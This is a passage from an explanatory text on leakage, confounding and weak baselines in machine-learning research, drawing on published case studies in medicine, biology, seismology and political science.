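Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define leakage more broadly, as a spurious relationship between the inputs and the label that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. This includes pneumonia models that fail at a second hospital because that hospital produces its images differently. They acknowledge that earlier work did not count such sampling bias as leakage, but include it because it also inflates the estimate of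 performance. The narrower meaning is more useful for deciding what to do next, because repairing a leak requires a new test, but retesting a model does not remove a shortcut.

Their taxonomy has eight types.

| Type of leakage | Example |
|---|---|
| No separate test set | Researchers report the accuracy on the training cases |
| Preprocessing training and test data together | They copy rare cases to balance the classes before splitting, so copies land on both sides |
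| Selecting features on all the data | They pick the genes that best separate all the patients, then split |
| Duplicates | The same case appears in both sets |
| Illegitimate features | Blood-pressure drugs serve as a predictor of high blood pressure |
| Temporal leakage | The training set contains later cases than the test set |
| Dependence between training and test cases | Slides from one patient land on both sides |
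| Sampling bias in the test set | Researchers leave out borderline cases of autism, which are the hardest to diagnose |

Leakage from feature selection is easy to underestimate because no patient appears in both the training and test sets. Suppose a study measures 10,000 genes in 50 patients, and none of the genes is related to the disease. The gene most correlated with the diagnosis will still have a correlation coefficient of about 0.5 by chance. If the researchers select genes using all 50 patients, they will choose ones that happen to fit the test patients too, and a model built on noise will appear to work. They need to repeat the selection within each training set, using only the patients in that set.

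In 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields, using 22 earlier publications that had found such errors. By May 2024, their online list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields, from 41 publications. The total can't show how common the errors are, because some fields have received much more scrutiny than others and the share of affected papers varies widely. A single review of legal research found 156 of the 648, out of 171 papers it examined, while one in neuroimaging found problems in 18 of 122. Most reviewers read only the papers and not the code, so they will have missed errors. In AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Kapoor and Narayanan call the total a vast underestimate.

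In a proposed "model info sheet" of 21 questions, researchers justify the separation of training and test data, the legitimacy of every feature, and the match between the test set and the population they make claims about. Reviewers can use the answers to challenge a study but need the code and data to verify them.

### Predicting civil wars

Kapoor and Narayanan examined research on predicting civil wars to see how much leakage can matter. Out of 124 papers, they found 12 that predicted civil war, used a train-test split and shared their complete code and data. Four of the 12 contained leakage, and these were the only ones that claimed complex machine learning models were better than logistic regression, a much older method that gives each input a single weight.

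The mechanism is clearest in the paper by Muchlinski and colleagues (2016). More than 95% of the values in their test set were missing, and 70 of the 90 variables had no values. The researchers filled the gaps with software that estimates a missing value from the other variables, and they included the label, war or peace, among those variables. If a test case was a war, the software filled in values typical of wars in the training data. The model then predicted the label from values partly derived from that label.

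The preprint version, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), shows that the AUC of the random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, fell from a reported 0.94 to 0.64 once the imputation used only training data. The AUCs of three logistic regressions fell from 0.69–0.90 to 0.54–0.68, which put the best of them slightly ahead of the random forest. Leakage had favoured the more complex model because the filled-in values clustered in narrow ranges. Decision trees can pick out such a range, but a logistic regression can only use whether a value is high or low.

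Kapoor and Narayanan also simulated the error with one variable. Its values follow a bell curve centred on 0 for peace and on 1 for war, so the best classifier is right about 69% of the time. If 95% of the values go missing and someone fills them in without using the label, the best possible accuracy falls to about 51%, because a filled-in value contains no information about that case. With the faulty method, measured accuracy rose as more values went missing.

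They also compared a shuffled test with a test in time order for another of the four papers, Wang (2019). The reported AUC of AdaBoost, another complex model, fell from 0.94 to 0.82 when they corrected the imputation but still shuffled the years, and to 0.77 when they trained on the years before 1988 and tested on later ones. The best logistic regression stayed at 0.80 or 0.81 throughout. AdaBoost was still slightly ahead of it on the shuffled data, but fell behind when tested in time order, which is how anyone would use a forecast.

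Tests on rare events can be very imprecise even without leakage. One of the other papers had only 11 outbreaks of civil war in its test set. Its model had an AUC of 0.85, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.66 to 0.95, and Kapoor and Narayanan found no significant advantage over the models the paper claimed to outperform.

### Several recordings of one patient

Phones and wearable sensors make it easy to record the same person hundreds of times. Saeb and colleagues illustrate the danger of splitting such recordings at random with four hypothetical people and a model that diagnoses Parkinson's disease from walking speed. The two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and the two with Parkinson's at 0.6 and 0.2. If each person supplies ten recordings and the researchers split these at random, the model can be 100% accurate because it can identify each person by speed. If the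 researchers leave out one person at a time, the model misclassifies the slower healthy person and the faster patient, and accuracy drops to about 50%.

They found a similar gap in real data, using phone recordings of 30 people who were sitting, standing, lying down, walking, and going up or down stairs. When they split the recordings at random, the model misclassified only 2%, even with two people in the dataset. When they split by person, the error was 27% with two people and between 7% and 9% with all 30. Everyone in this dataset did all six activities, so identifying the person would not have revealed the activity. The error was probably lower with the random split because the training set contained examples of how each test person moved.

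Saeb and colleagues then reviewed 62 studies that used phones or wearable sensors to predict clinical outcomes. The 28 studies that split their data by recording had a median error of 5.6%, compared with 13.0% for those that split by person. The studies dealt with different diseases and devices, so the split may not explain the whole difference, but the difference is in the direction we would expect from the experiments. The two groups of papers received about the same number of citations.

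A reviewer with access to the data can measure the problem. In *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019) shuffle the diagnoses between people, giving all of one person's recordings the same new diagnosis. This destroys any link between the recordings and the disease but leaves each person recognisable. They then split the recordings at random, train a model and measure its AUC, and repeat the whole procedure 1,000 times. If the model can't benefit from recognising people, the AUCs will centre on 0.5.

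For voice recordings from 22 people, half of whom had Parkinson's, the AUCs for shuffled diagnoses centred on 0.95. The AUC for the true diagnoses was no higher, so the apparently excellent result was no evidence that the model had detected the disease. For recordings of finger tapping from 22 people, the true diagnoses gave a higher AUC than nearly all the shuffled ones, which means the model had learned something about Parkinson's as well as about the individuals. The AUCs for shuffled diagnoses fell as the researchers included more people, because individuals are harder to tell apart in a larger group.

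The same weakness appeared in movement data from children with and without autism. In *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism*, classifiers trained on a random split of the recordings classified every child correctly.

### Hospital signatures on tissue slides

A split by patient still leaves patients from the same hospital on both sides. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, studied this problem in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection of tumour samples from many hospitals. Hospitals differ in how they preserve, stain and scan tissue. Networks could identify which hospital had supplied a slide with an average AUC between 0.964 and 0.998, depending on the cancer. Standardising the colours lowered the average AUC, but it stayed above 0.850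 for every cancer and method. A network that received only the patients' clinical characteristics averaged 0.623, so the networks given slides probably relied mostly on the slides' appearance rather than the mix of patients.

The patients also differed between hospitals in ancestry, tumour stage, survival and many other respects. A network could therefore predict these features partly by recognising the hospital. Howard and colleagues trained networks to predict 58 features in six types of cancer, first with a split that ignored the hospital and then with one that kept each hospital's patients together.

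| Feature and cancer | AUC, hospitals on both sides | AUC, hospitals kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry, breast | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Genetic ancestry, squamous lung | 0.789 | 0.504 |
| Genetic ancestry, colorectal | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| RHOA mutation, head and neck | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| ALK gene fusion, squamous lung | 0.678 | 0.404 |
| Mucinous tumour type, colorectal | 0.788 | 0.712 |

Across all 58 features, AUC fell by 0.069 on average. Of the 56 features that the networks could predict when the same hospitals appeared in both the training and test sets, 20 were no longer detectable when the researchers kept each hospital in only one set. Features with a visible basis in the tissue were much less affected. AUC hardly changed for tumour grade in head and neck cancer or for oestrogen-receptor status in breast cancer, and some mutations, such as BRAF in colorectal cancer, also remained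 detectable.

The University of Chicago was the only contributor of breast cancer slides whose patients mostly had African ancestry. Networks trained with the ordinary split wrongly predicted African ancestry for Chicago's European patients significantly more often than networks trained without any Chicago slides. This is direct evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut, though it comes from only 20 patients, three of them European.

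Keeping each hospital's patients together makes the parts harder to balance. Howard and colleagues used quadratic programming, an optimisation method, to group the hospitals into three parts with shares of each class as equal as possible. For 32 of the 58 features, the result was as well balanced as an ordinary split. Seven features, all in colorectal cancer, were substantially imbalanced because fewer hospitals had contributed patients. For microsatellite instability, a defect in DNA repair, one part contained more than three quarters of the patients with a known result.

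Some of the falls may be due to chance, since several of the mutations were rare. An AUC of 0.404 is worse than guessing, which is a reason to distrust the precise figure. Biological differences between patients could also explain part of the decline. Howard and colleagues see the method as an easy way to identify predictions that are likely to fail external validation, and still recommend external validation for the rest.

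### How normalisation gave each cancer its own label

One of the best-known cases of leakage in biology also used TCGA data. In 2020, Poore and colleagues reported that 32 of 33 cancer types had a distinctive mixture of microbes. They searched the DNA and RNA sequences of 17,625 samples for traces of bacteria and viruses. Most of their models for telling cancers apart, or tumours from normal tissue, were 95% to 100% accurate. They also reported that microbial DNA in blood could identify cancers, which suggested a new kind of blood test.

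Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, reanalysed the data and found two errors. The first inflated the bacterial counts. Sequencing produces millions of short stretches of DNA sequence called reads, and nearly all the reads from a tumour are human. Poore and colleagues removed the reads that had already matched the human genome, but 1.4 to 3.3 million human reads per sample remained in the three cancers that Gihawi and colleagues checked. Poore and colleagues then used software to compare the remaining reads with a database of microbial genomes that did not include the human genome. Many of the bacterial genomes were unfinished drafts containing stray pieces of human DNA, so the software counted human reads as bacterial. In bladder cancer, the original analysis found an average of 560,000 reads per sample from the bacterium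 *Streptococcus*, and the reanalysis found 36.

To confirm the cause, Gihawi and colleagues compared the reads from one bladder tumour with a database that contained only *Streptococcus* genomes. They found 1.4 million matches, of which 98.1% were human DNA. When they added the human genome to the database, the number of *Streptococcus* matches fell to 10,792.

The near-perfect scores came largely from the second error, in normalisation. Wrong counts would only add noise if the errors were unrelated to the cancer type. Poore and colleagues had transformed the counts to remove technical differences between batches of samples, but this gave samples of the same cancer similar artificial values. For example, none of the 79 samples of adrenocortical carcinoma, a cancer of the adrenal gland, contained any reads from a virus called *Hepandensovirus*. After normalisation, 71 of them had the value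 3.078874655, and only 77 of all the other samples had a value that low or lower. Classifying every sample at or below that value as adrenocortical carcinoma would find 90% of the cases and wrongly flag about 0.4% of the full set. The virus was the most important feature in one of the models for recognising this cancer, although only one sample in the dataset contained any reads from it.

An invented example shows how batch correction can have this effect. Suppose every count is zero, and the software adds 0.3 to all values from one laboratory and subtracts 0.2 from all values from another. If the first laboratory handled mostly kidney tumours, a value of 0.3 now indicates a kidney tumour. Splitting the samples afterwards can't help, because the artificial values are already in both the training and test samples. Researchers need to split first, fit the correction to the training samples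 only, and then apply it to each test sample without using its diagnosis.

*Nature* retracted the paper in 2024, and a 2025 paper used the same framework to predict survival and drug response, according to *Interkingdom microbiome physiology in colorectal cancer*. *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* recounted the microbes in 5,734 TCGA samples and found that the retracted paper's counts were often more than 1,000 times too high. It also identified at least a dozen other studies that had already used them.

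The original researchers defend their conclusions in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*, citing support from an independent cohort. *Demography-dependent variability in the human tumor mycobiome* notes that they refined their methods in a later study and consider the criticisms answered. Some cancers may still have characteristic microbes, and a few bacteria and viruses certainly cause cancer. But the original accuracy figures are not evidence of characteristic microbes, because a model could reach them using viruses that were not present.

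### Near-duplicates among proteins and molecules

Developers can usually split clinical data by patient or hospital identifier, but proteins and molecules have less obvious groupings. Evolution produces families of proteins with similar sequences, and chemists make long series of compounds that differ by a few atoms. A random split leaves similar proteins or compounds in both the training and test sets. Khang, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation crisis in artificial intelligence‐driven computational biology*, call this the doppelgänger problem.

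To split data by similarity, developers first need a way to measure it. For proteins, they can align two sequences and calculate the percentage of positions with the same amino acid. For small molecules, they often list the structural fragments in each and compute the Tanimoto coefficient, the number of shared fragments divided by the number that occur in either molecule. If one molecule has 40 fragments, another has 45, and they share 35, the coefficient is 35/(40 + 45 − 35) = 0.7.

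The developers then set a similarity threshold and put any two cases above it on the same side of the split. If A resembles B and B resembles C, all three must stay together, even if A and C have little in common. Such chains can merge much of a dataset into one group, leaving little data for testing. Raising the threshold avoids this but allows more related cases to fall on opposite sides of the split.

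DeepFam, a program that predicts a protein's function from its sequence, has weaknesses that a random split can hide. According to Khang and colleagues, it performed well on proteins that closely resembled its training data but poorly on proteins with unusual sequences from known families. It gave confident wrong answers when a protein's function was absent from the training data.

Models that predict how strongly a small molecule binds to a protein have the same difficulty, and comparing protein sequences alone isn't enough to find the near-duplicates. A test case is easy if the training set contains a similar protein with a similar molecule in a similar position. Graber and colleagues (2025) compared all three to make CleanSplit, a version of a standard training set without near-duplicates of the test cases or redundant training cases. When they retrained leading models on CleanSplit, performance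 on the standard test fell substantially, but their own model still scored highly. The smaller training set may explain part of the drop, although their own model's result suggests that the remaining data were enough to train a good model.

A split by date does not solve this problem either. Co-folding models predict the joint structure of a protein and the molecule bound to it. Developers commonly test them on structures released after a cutoff date, but many of these closely resemble older ones. Škrinjar and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark Runs N' Poses from structures released after the models' training cutoff and grouped them by similarity to the training structures. The models did well on familiar structures and much worse on unfamiliar ones, a gap that an average over all the new structures would have hidden. The researchers concluded that the models had largely memorised how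 molecules bind.

Related examples can also be hard to recognise in other kinds of data. These include experiments with cell-perturbation models, which predict how cells respond when researchers switch off a gene, and medical exam questions that a language model may have memorised.

### When a strict split is too strict

Some models will mostly handle cases that resemble their training data. A chemist improving a known drug needs predictions for close relatives of compounds the laboratory has already measured. A hospital may want a model only for its own patients, and a phone app may follow one person for years. For these uses, a test on unfamiliar molecules, hospitals or people can make a helpful model look useless.

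Kapoor and Narayanan's definition of leakage excludes dependence between training and test cases if the claim concerns cases with the same dependence. Saeb and colleagues likewise accept recordings of one person in both the training and test sets when the aim is to follow that person's condition, provided the researchers split the recordings by time.

A separate objection to splitting by person applies to small datasets. Max Little argues in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies* (2017), a reply to Saeb and colleagues, that this kind of split leaves an important problem unsolved, which Chaibub Neto and colleagues summarise as underfitting. If there are few participants and they differ a great deal, leaving one out may remove the only example of a certain pattern from the training data, so the test underestimates what a model trained on everyone could do. Adding participants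 would reduce this problem. Chaibub Neto and colleagues found some underfitting in their own Parkinson's data, but their results did not support the idea that it alone explained the gap between the two kinds of split.

More participants are not always available. *Whole blood gene expression within days after total-body irradiation* describes a study with three blood samples from each of 24 minipigs, in which each model was trained on 22 animals and tested on the other two. It argues that splitting by sample overestimates performance and splitting by animal underestimates it, and recommends reporting the results of both. True performance may well lie between the two results, but if they are far apart and the model will be used on new patients, the lower one is the safer basis for a decision.

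With enough data, it is better to report accuracy separately for each level of similarity. Khang and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which method A classifies 95% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones correctly, while method B gets 99% and 60%. Method B is better on both. But if someone tests A on 900 easy cases and 100 hard ones, and B on 100 easy cases and 900 hard ones, A scores 90.5% overall and B only 63.9%.

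Separate figures for easy and hard cases also let users calculate the accuracy to expect on their own mix. A chemist whose queries are 90% easy can expect 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 60% = 95.1% from method B, while one whose queries are 90% hard can expect 63.9%. A laboratory can estimate its mix by comparing its recent queries with the training set, using the same similarity measure as the test.

A high score on familiar cases may be a poor reason to choose a complicated model. Khang and colleagues point out that simpler methods could often classify the proteins that DeepFam classified easily.

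## Comparing the model with simple baselines

A model's test score is easier to judge alongside the score of a much simpler baseline on the same cases. The first baseline is a simple rule, or a small model built from variables that clinicians already have, such as age or tumour grade. The second is a model trained only on nuisance variables, which describe how the data were produced, such as the scanner, the site and the time of the order. For a model that answers exam questions about images, the equivalent is to test it without the images.

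| Result | What follows | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| A simple clinical baseline scores about as high as the model | The model adds little overall to what clinicians know | It may add more within some groups of patients |
| The model scores much higher than the clinical baseline | It uses something else in the input | That could be the disease or a spurious cue |
| A nuisance-only model scores nearly as high as the model | The data offer a strong shortcut | Whether the model uses it |
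| A nuisance-only model scores near chance | The recorded nuisance variables probably can't explain the score | Unrecorded ones still might |

The third row is the easiest to misread. At the invented Hospital A, a nuisance-only model, which uses just the scanner type, would have an accuracy of 90% and an AUC of 0.90. The full model, which uses both the scanner and the real sign, has an accuracy of 90% and an AUC of 0.95. The full model does rely on the scanner, but this comparison can't show that. The nuisance-only baseline depends only on the records, so it is the same for the sign-only model, which ignores the scanner.

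The baseline's result is also not a share of the full score. A baseline using only the scanner reaches almost nine tenths of the full model's margin over chance, and one using only the sign reaches two thirds. These fractions add up to more than one because the two cues often point to the same answer.

### Aftershocks and a weak comparator

In 2018, DeVries and colleagues at Harvard and Google reported in *Nature* that a deep neural network could predict where the aftershocks of a large earthquake occur. It had an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.58 for Coulomb stress, a traditional physical measure. The network had 13,451 adjustable parameters and received 12 numbers for each map cell, all derived from the estimated change in stress.

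Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, obtained the same AUC from a logistic regression with two parameters and one input, the sum of the absolute stress components. The two models also had the same precision, the share of positive answers that are correct, at 5.4%. A second regression replaced stress with the distance r from the rupture and the average slip d of the fault, both in metres:

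P(aftershock) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[10.18 − 2.32 log₁₀ r + 1.16 log₁₀ d])).

Its AUC was 0.86, and its coefficients are easy to interpret. A cell ten times as far away has about a tenth of the odds of an aftershock, and ten times the slip roughly triples the odds.

The network had looked impressive because it was compared with Coulomb stress, a weak baseline. Mignan and Broccardo point out that members of the same team had already reached an AUC of about 0.85 with simple stress measures in 2017. Mignan (2019), in *Forecasting aftershocks*, adds that seismologists have long known that aftershocks become rarer with distance, and that deep learning is unnecessary for a table with 12 columns.

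The network's cue, distance from the rupture, is a real predictor rather than a spurious one, and it should work for the next earthquake too. The baseline refutes only the idea that the network had found something simpler methods could not. In *Issues with Deep Learning of Aftershocks by DeVries*, Shah, a data scientist, raised a separate concern about possible leakage and test scores that were higher than the training scores. DeVries and her co-author Meade replied that they had wanted insight into aftershock patterns and had achieved it (Synced, 2019). An equation with three coefficients seems to provide that insight at least as well.

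### Predicting what a gene does

Biologists can switch a gene on or off in living cells and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. They can't try every combination, so developers train models to predict the results. In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared seven deep-learning models with deliberately simple rules. Five of the seven were foundation models pretrained on large collections of single-cell data.

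The first task was to predict the effect of activating two genes at once. The data covered 100 single genes and 124 pairs. The researchers trained the models on all the single genes and half the pairs, tested them on the other half, and repeated this with five random splits. The additive baseline predicts

y_A + y_B − y_0,

where y_A and y_B are the logarithms of gene activity after activating A or B alone, and y_0 is the value in untreated cells. If A raises some gene's value by 1 and B raises it by 0.5, the baseline predicts a rise of 1.5. It uses no data on pairs, yet every deep model had a substantially larger error.

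The additive rule cannot, by definition, predict an interaction, where two genes together have an effect that we would not expect from their separate effects. Interactions are the main reason to want a complex model, so Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also compared the models' ability to find them with that of a rule that always predicts no change from untreated cells. None of the models found interactions better than this rule did.

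The second task used genes that were not perturbed in the training data. One baseline predicted the average result of all the training perturbations, whatever the gene. No deep model in this test consistently beat it. *Systema* reports a similar result on ten datasets, where averages over perturbed cells performed about as well as three established models. An average can do this well only if different perturbations change cells in similar ways. A model can then score highly by learning the common response without learning what any particular gene does.

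Models could, however, learn something about individual genes. In this task, a linear model that also used data from another perturbation experiment consistently outperformed all the others. Pretraining on general collections of single-cell data helped only slightly.

The developers of these models had published comparisons with baselines, but some of the baselines were easy to beat. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* compared GEARS with a rule that predicts no change, a method based on gene networks, and CPA, an older deep learning model. According to Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, CPA was not designed for unseen genes, and the linear model in another developer's comparison seems to have predicted no change for every unseen perturbation.

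Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines. To reduce the risk of misusing a model, they asked the original developers to review their code. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, also found that a simple baseline outperformed the best deep models. However, the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* cites newer benchmarks with metrics on which foundation models do better, and leaves the question open. In 2026, *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reported that a simple method did better on four datasets, but on a different task, predicting how a new group of cells responds to a known stimulus. Some developers now test their models against baselines that are harder to beat. *PerturbNet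 predicts single-cell responses to unseen chemical and genetic perturbations* compares its model with the linear baseline of Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues.

A hospital can also benefit when a simpler model performs almost as well as a complex one. *A clinical decision support tool for accurate hip fracture prediction* used registry data on 3.5 million Swedish adults to predict who would break a hip. A deep model with 2,500 variables had an AUC of 0.89 for fractures within a year, and a version with 35 variables had an AUC of 0.88. Cox models, a standard type of regression for predicting the time until an event, performed almost as well. Clinicians can check 35 variables one by one for traces of how the data were collected, but they could hardly do that with 2,500.

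### Tumour grade and cancer biomarkers

Some cancer drugs work only in tumours with a certain biomarker, such as a mutation in a particular gene. Laboratories test for biomarkers directly, but many research groups have trained networks to predict them from the ordinary stained tissue slides that hospitals already make. In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (2026), Dawood and colleagues at the University of Warwick examined such models using data from 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer. They trained the models on TCGA, the collection in which Howard and colleagues found hospital signatures, and also tested them on a second collection, CPTAC.

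The simple baseline was tumour grade, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the tumour looks under the microscope. The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* reports that, for certain biomarkers, the models were just over 80% accurate, compared with about 75% for grade alone. The university did not name the biomarkers or the exact metric, so the gap of about five points is only a rough guide. Kim Branson of the drug company GSK, a co-author, argues that a model that provides no more information than the grade has only automated a shortcut.

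Two methods can reach similar scores in different ways, so a small gap does not show that the models were using grade. The researchers therefore also stratified the patients, dividing them into groups that share the same value of a suspected confounder and testing the model within each group. They first measured which biomarkers tended to occur together or exclude each other. They then tested each model separately in patients with and without a second biomarker, and used permutation tests to check for bias.

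The clearest example is colorectal cancer, where tumours with microsatellite instability (MSI), the defect in DNA repair, often also have a mutation in the BRAF gene. In their replies to referees, included in Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File*, the researchers report that AUC fell substantially when they predicted MSI among tumours with the same BRAF status. They saw a similar pattern when they predicted BRAF among tumours with the same MSI status. A model sold as a BRAF test might therefore partly detect MSI. This matters because MSI makes a tumour a good candidate for immunotherapy, whereas doctors treat the common BRAF mutation with drugs that block BRAF and related signals. Splitting the data by hospital would not reveal this problem, because the two biomarkers tend to occur together at most hospitals.

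Grade had a similar effect on predictions of mutations in TP53, a gene that normally suppresses tumours. The table shows results for endometrial cancer. Both models used slide features from TITAN, a foundation model pretrained on 330,000 slides.

| Patients | Model | AUC, all grades | AUC, high-grade only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCGA | Predicts one biomarker | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| TCGA | Predicts several at once | 0.86 | 0.77 |
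| CPTAC | Predicts one biomarker | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| CPTAC | Predicts several at once | 0.74 | 0.60 |

The researchers added the TITAN models after a referee asked whether the problem was specific to the two network designs in the first version. Another referee suspected that differences between populations explained the results, so the researchers repeated the breast cancer analysis in 717 White patients. The AUC for oestrogen-receptor status was 0.85 overall and 0.66 in the lowest-grade tumours. They also trained separate TP53 models for each breast cancer grade, and the AUC fell from 0.84 to about 0.73. Smaller training sets could explain part of that fall, but they can't explain why performance fell when only the test patients changed.

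### How stratifying changes the question

The AUC for all patients also compares tumours of different grades, while the AUC within a stratum compares only tumours of the same grade, so a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

Suppose, in an invented dataset, that 80 of 100 tumours with a mutation are high-grade, as are 20 of 100 tumours without it. If we pick one tumour of each kind at random, they have the same grade in 32% of cases (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8). In 64% of cases the mutated tumour has the higher grade, and in 4% the lower. A model that always ranks high-grade tumours above low-grade ones therefore has an overall AUC of

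0.32 × (AUC within grades) + 0.64.

A model that uses only tumour grade has an overall AUC of 0.80 and an AUC of 0.5 within grades. If it can also distinguish tumours with the mutation from others of the same grade, with an AUC of 0.70, its overall AUC rises only to about 0.86. This is a gain of 0.06 over the grade baseline, compared with a gain of 0.20 within grades. A hospital that compares only overall AUCs can therefore underestimate a model that adds information beyond grade, and can also overestimate a model that detects only grade.

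The relevant AUC depends on what the user already knows. A pathologist who has graded the tumour needs to know how well the model distinguishes mutated from unmutated tumours of that grade. A researcher searching an archive of ungraded slides may care more about the overall AUC, provided that grade and mutation are related in the archive as they were in the test data.

Strata are also small, so AUC estimates within them are imprecise. In the hypothetical high-grade group, with 80 tumours that have the mutation and 20 that don't, the 95% confidence interval around an AUC of 0.70 is roughly 0.58 to 0.82. Dawood and colleagues recommend choosing the strata in advance and recruiting enough patients for each one.

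A model's AUC can fall within strata even if the model uses no spurious cue. If the mutation itself makes tumour cells look more abnormal, holding grade constant removes some of the real signal, as with matching on symptoms in the cough recordings. A narrower range of patients can also be harder to rank.

The Warwick study's most dramatic result is hard to interpret for a related reason. One TP53 model had an AUC of 0.70 in high-grade endometrial tumours from TCGA but 0.36, which is worse than guessing, in those from CPTAC. The researchers attribute the fall to a weaker link between high grade and TP53 mutations in CPTAC. But all the tumours in this comparison were high-grade, and AUC does not depend on how common the mutation is among them. The weaker link could explain the fall only if the model also ranked tumours by finer differences in appearance, and those differences were related to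 the mutation differently in CPTAC. A small sample may also have contributed.

### Hip fractures from hospital records

Nuisance-only models are rarer in published studies than clinical baselines. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) built one using a dataset of 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients in New York's Mount Sinai hospitals. About 3% of the X-rays showed a fracture. The model's inputs were patient variables, such as age, pain and a recent fall, and hospital variables, such as the scanner, department, order priority and wait before the scan.

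| Input | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| X-ray image | 0.78 |
| Patient variables | 0.79 |
| Hospital variables | 0.89 |
| All three | 0.91 |

The hospital variables predicted fractures better than the image model did, and adding the image to them brought no improvement. A network could also detect many of these variables from the image alone, including the scanner model (AUC 1.00) and a priority order (AUC 0.79). The image model could therefore have used these variables as a shortcut, but these results did not show that it had.

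Badgeley and colleagues matched patients with and without fractures on more and more variables and retested the image model each time. Its AUC was 0.77 on a random sample with equal numbers of both groups and 0.76 after matching on age and sex. It fell to 0.67 after matching on all the patient variables and to 0.52 (confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58) after matching on the hospital variables too. The model had apparently learned almost nothing about fractures beyond what could be predicted from these variables. Matching only on age and sex, the more usual precaution, would not have revealed this.

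The image model was crude, which probably made the result more extreme. The researchers shrank the X-rays to 299 by 299 pixels and reduced each image to ten numbers that captured the largest differences between images. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of those ten numbers. This process could easily erase a fine fracture line but would almost certainly preserve differences between scanners.

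They also retested a model by Gale and colleagues, trained on emergency patients in Adelaide, and its AUC was 0.99 both before and after matching. That model first located the hip joint and then examined it at high resolution. It was also trained on about twice as many images, with a higher rate of fractures. Fewer variables were available for matching in Adelaide, so the test was less strict, but the AUC would still have dropped if the model had depended mainly on those variables. Models for the same diagnosis can therefore apparently differ in whether they depend on a hospital's practices.

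Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided refried beans or beer, which the images should not reveal. The AUCs were 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. The team traced these results to confounders. Dartmouth Health, where they work, gives differences in X-ray equipment and clinical site markers as examples. Trying to remove such cues helped only marginally because the networks used others.

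Drinking habits differ with sex and age, and both leave visible traces in a knee, so the model may have predicted beer drinking partly from them. Even so, the AUC of 0.73 for beer is a useful warning. When a study reports an AUC of about 0.7 for predicting some unexpected property of a patient from X-rays, a reader should first check how well the same images predict a label with no plausible connection to the knee.

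### When a proxy is good enough

A model that predicts a biomarker through a correlated feature can still be useful for deciding which patients to test. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have the biomarker, and a model flags 95 of them and rules out 360 of the other 900. A laboratory that tests only the flagged patients runs 635 tests instead of 1,000 and misses five patients with the biomarker, whether the model detects the biomarker itself or something that accompanies it.

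This works only while the link stays as strong as it was. If the model flags only 80 of the 100 patients it should flag at another hospital, it misses 20. The missed patients will also tend to be of the same kind, such as people with a BRAF mutation but no MSI, and a good overall score can hide this.

One Warwick referee asked why an oncologist would accept a prediction that is 90% accurate when a standard laboratory test is available. Dawood and colleagues agreed that current models should not replace molecular tests. They see a role for them in selecting patients for confirmatory testing, in studies with too little tissue left for more tests, and in choosing which samples merit expensive analysis during drug development. A proxy that cannot distinguish between two biomarkers that call for different treatments is much less suitable for choosing between drugs.

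Badgeley and colleagues also distinguish a model that acts alone from one that advises a doctor. A model that acts alone may benefit from patient and hospital variables even if nobody knows it uses them, but only while the hospital's routines stay the same. A doctor who combines the model's output with what she already knows may count the same evidence twice. At Hospital A, the model gives a patient with a portable scan and no sign a 69% probability of disease. A doctor who assumes that the model's output reflects only the lungs might multiply the odds by nine again because the patient was too ill to leave bed. She would then estimate the probability at 95%, when it is still 69%.

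Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image model's output with the patient variables as if the two were independent. This gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.79 for the patient variables alone and 0.86 for a model trained on the image and the variables together. The loss in AUC is modest, but counting the same information twice can distort the predicted probabilities much more. The researchers suggest giving the model the known variables explicitly, so that a doctor can see how much of a prediction comes from those variables and how much from the image.

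## Testing whether the model uses a suspected cue

In the hip-fracture study, a network could identify the scanner from an X-ray almost without error, but this did not show that the fracture model used this information. When an audit finds any such cue in the records or images, an analyst has to test the trained model to find out whether it relies on the cue or merely encodes it.

### Race in medical images

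In *Reading Race* (2021), Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. The networks did this well for several kinds of imaging, even with cropped, corrupted or noisy images. Clinical experts can't identify race from such images, so if a diagnostic model misclassified Black patients based on their race, a radiologist looking at the same images couldn't tell.

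The researchers trained these networks specifically to find race, so the result shows that race is highly detectable, in G-AUDIT's terms, but not whether any diagnostic model encodes it. To test that, an analyst freezes a trained diagnostic model and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict race from the model's internal features. Even if the probe predicted race perfectly, that would not show that the diagnosis depends on race.

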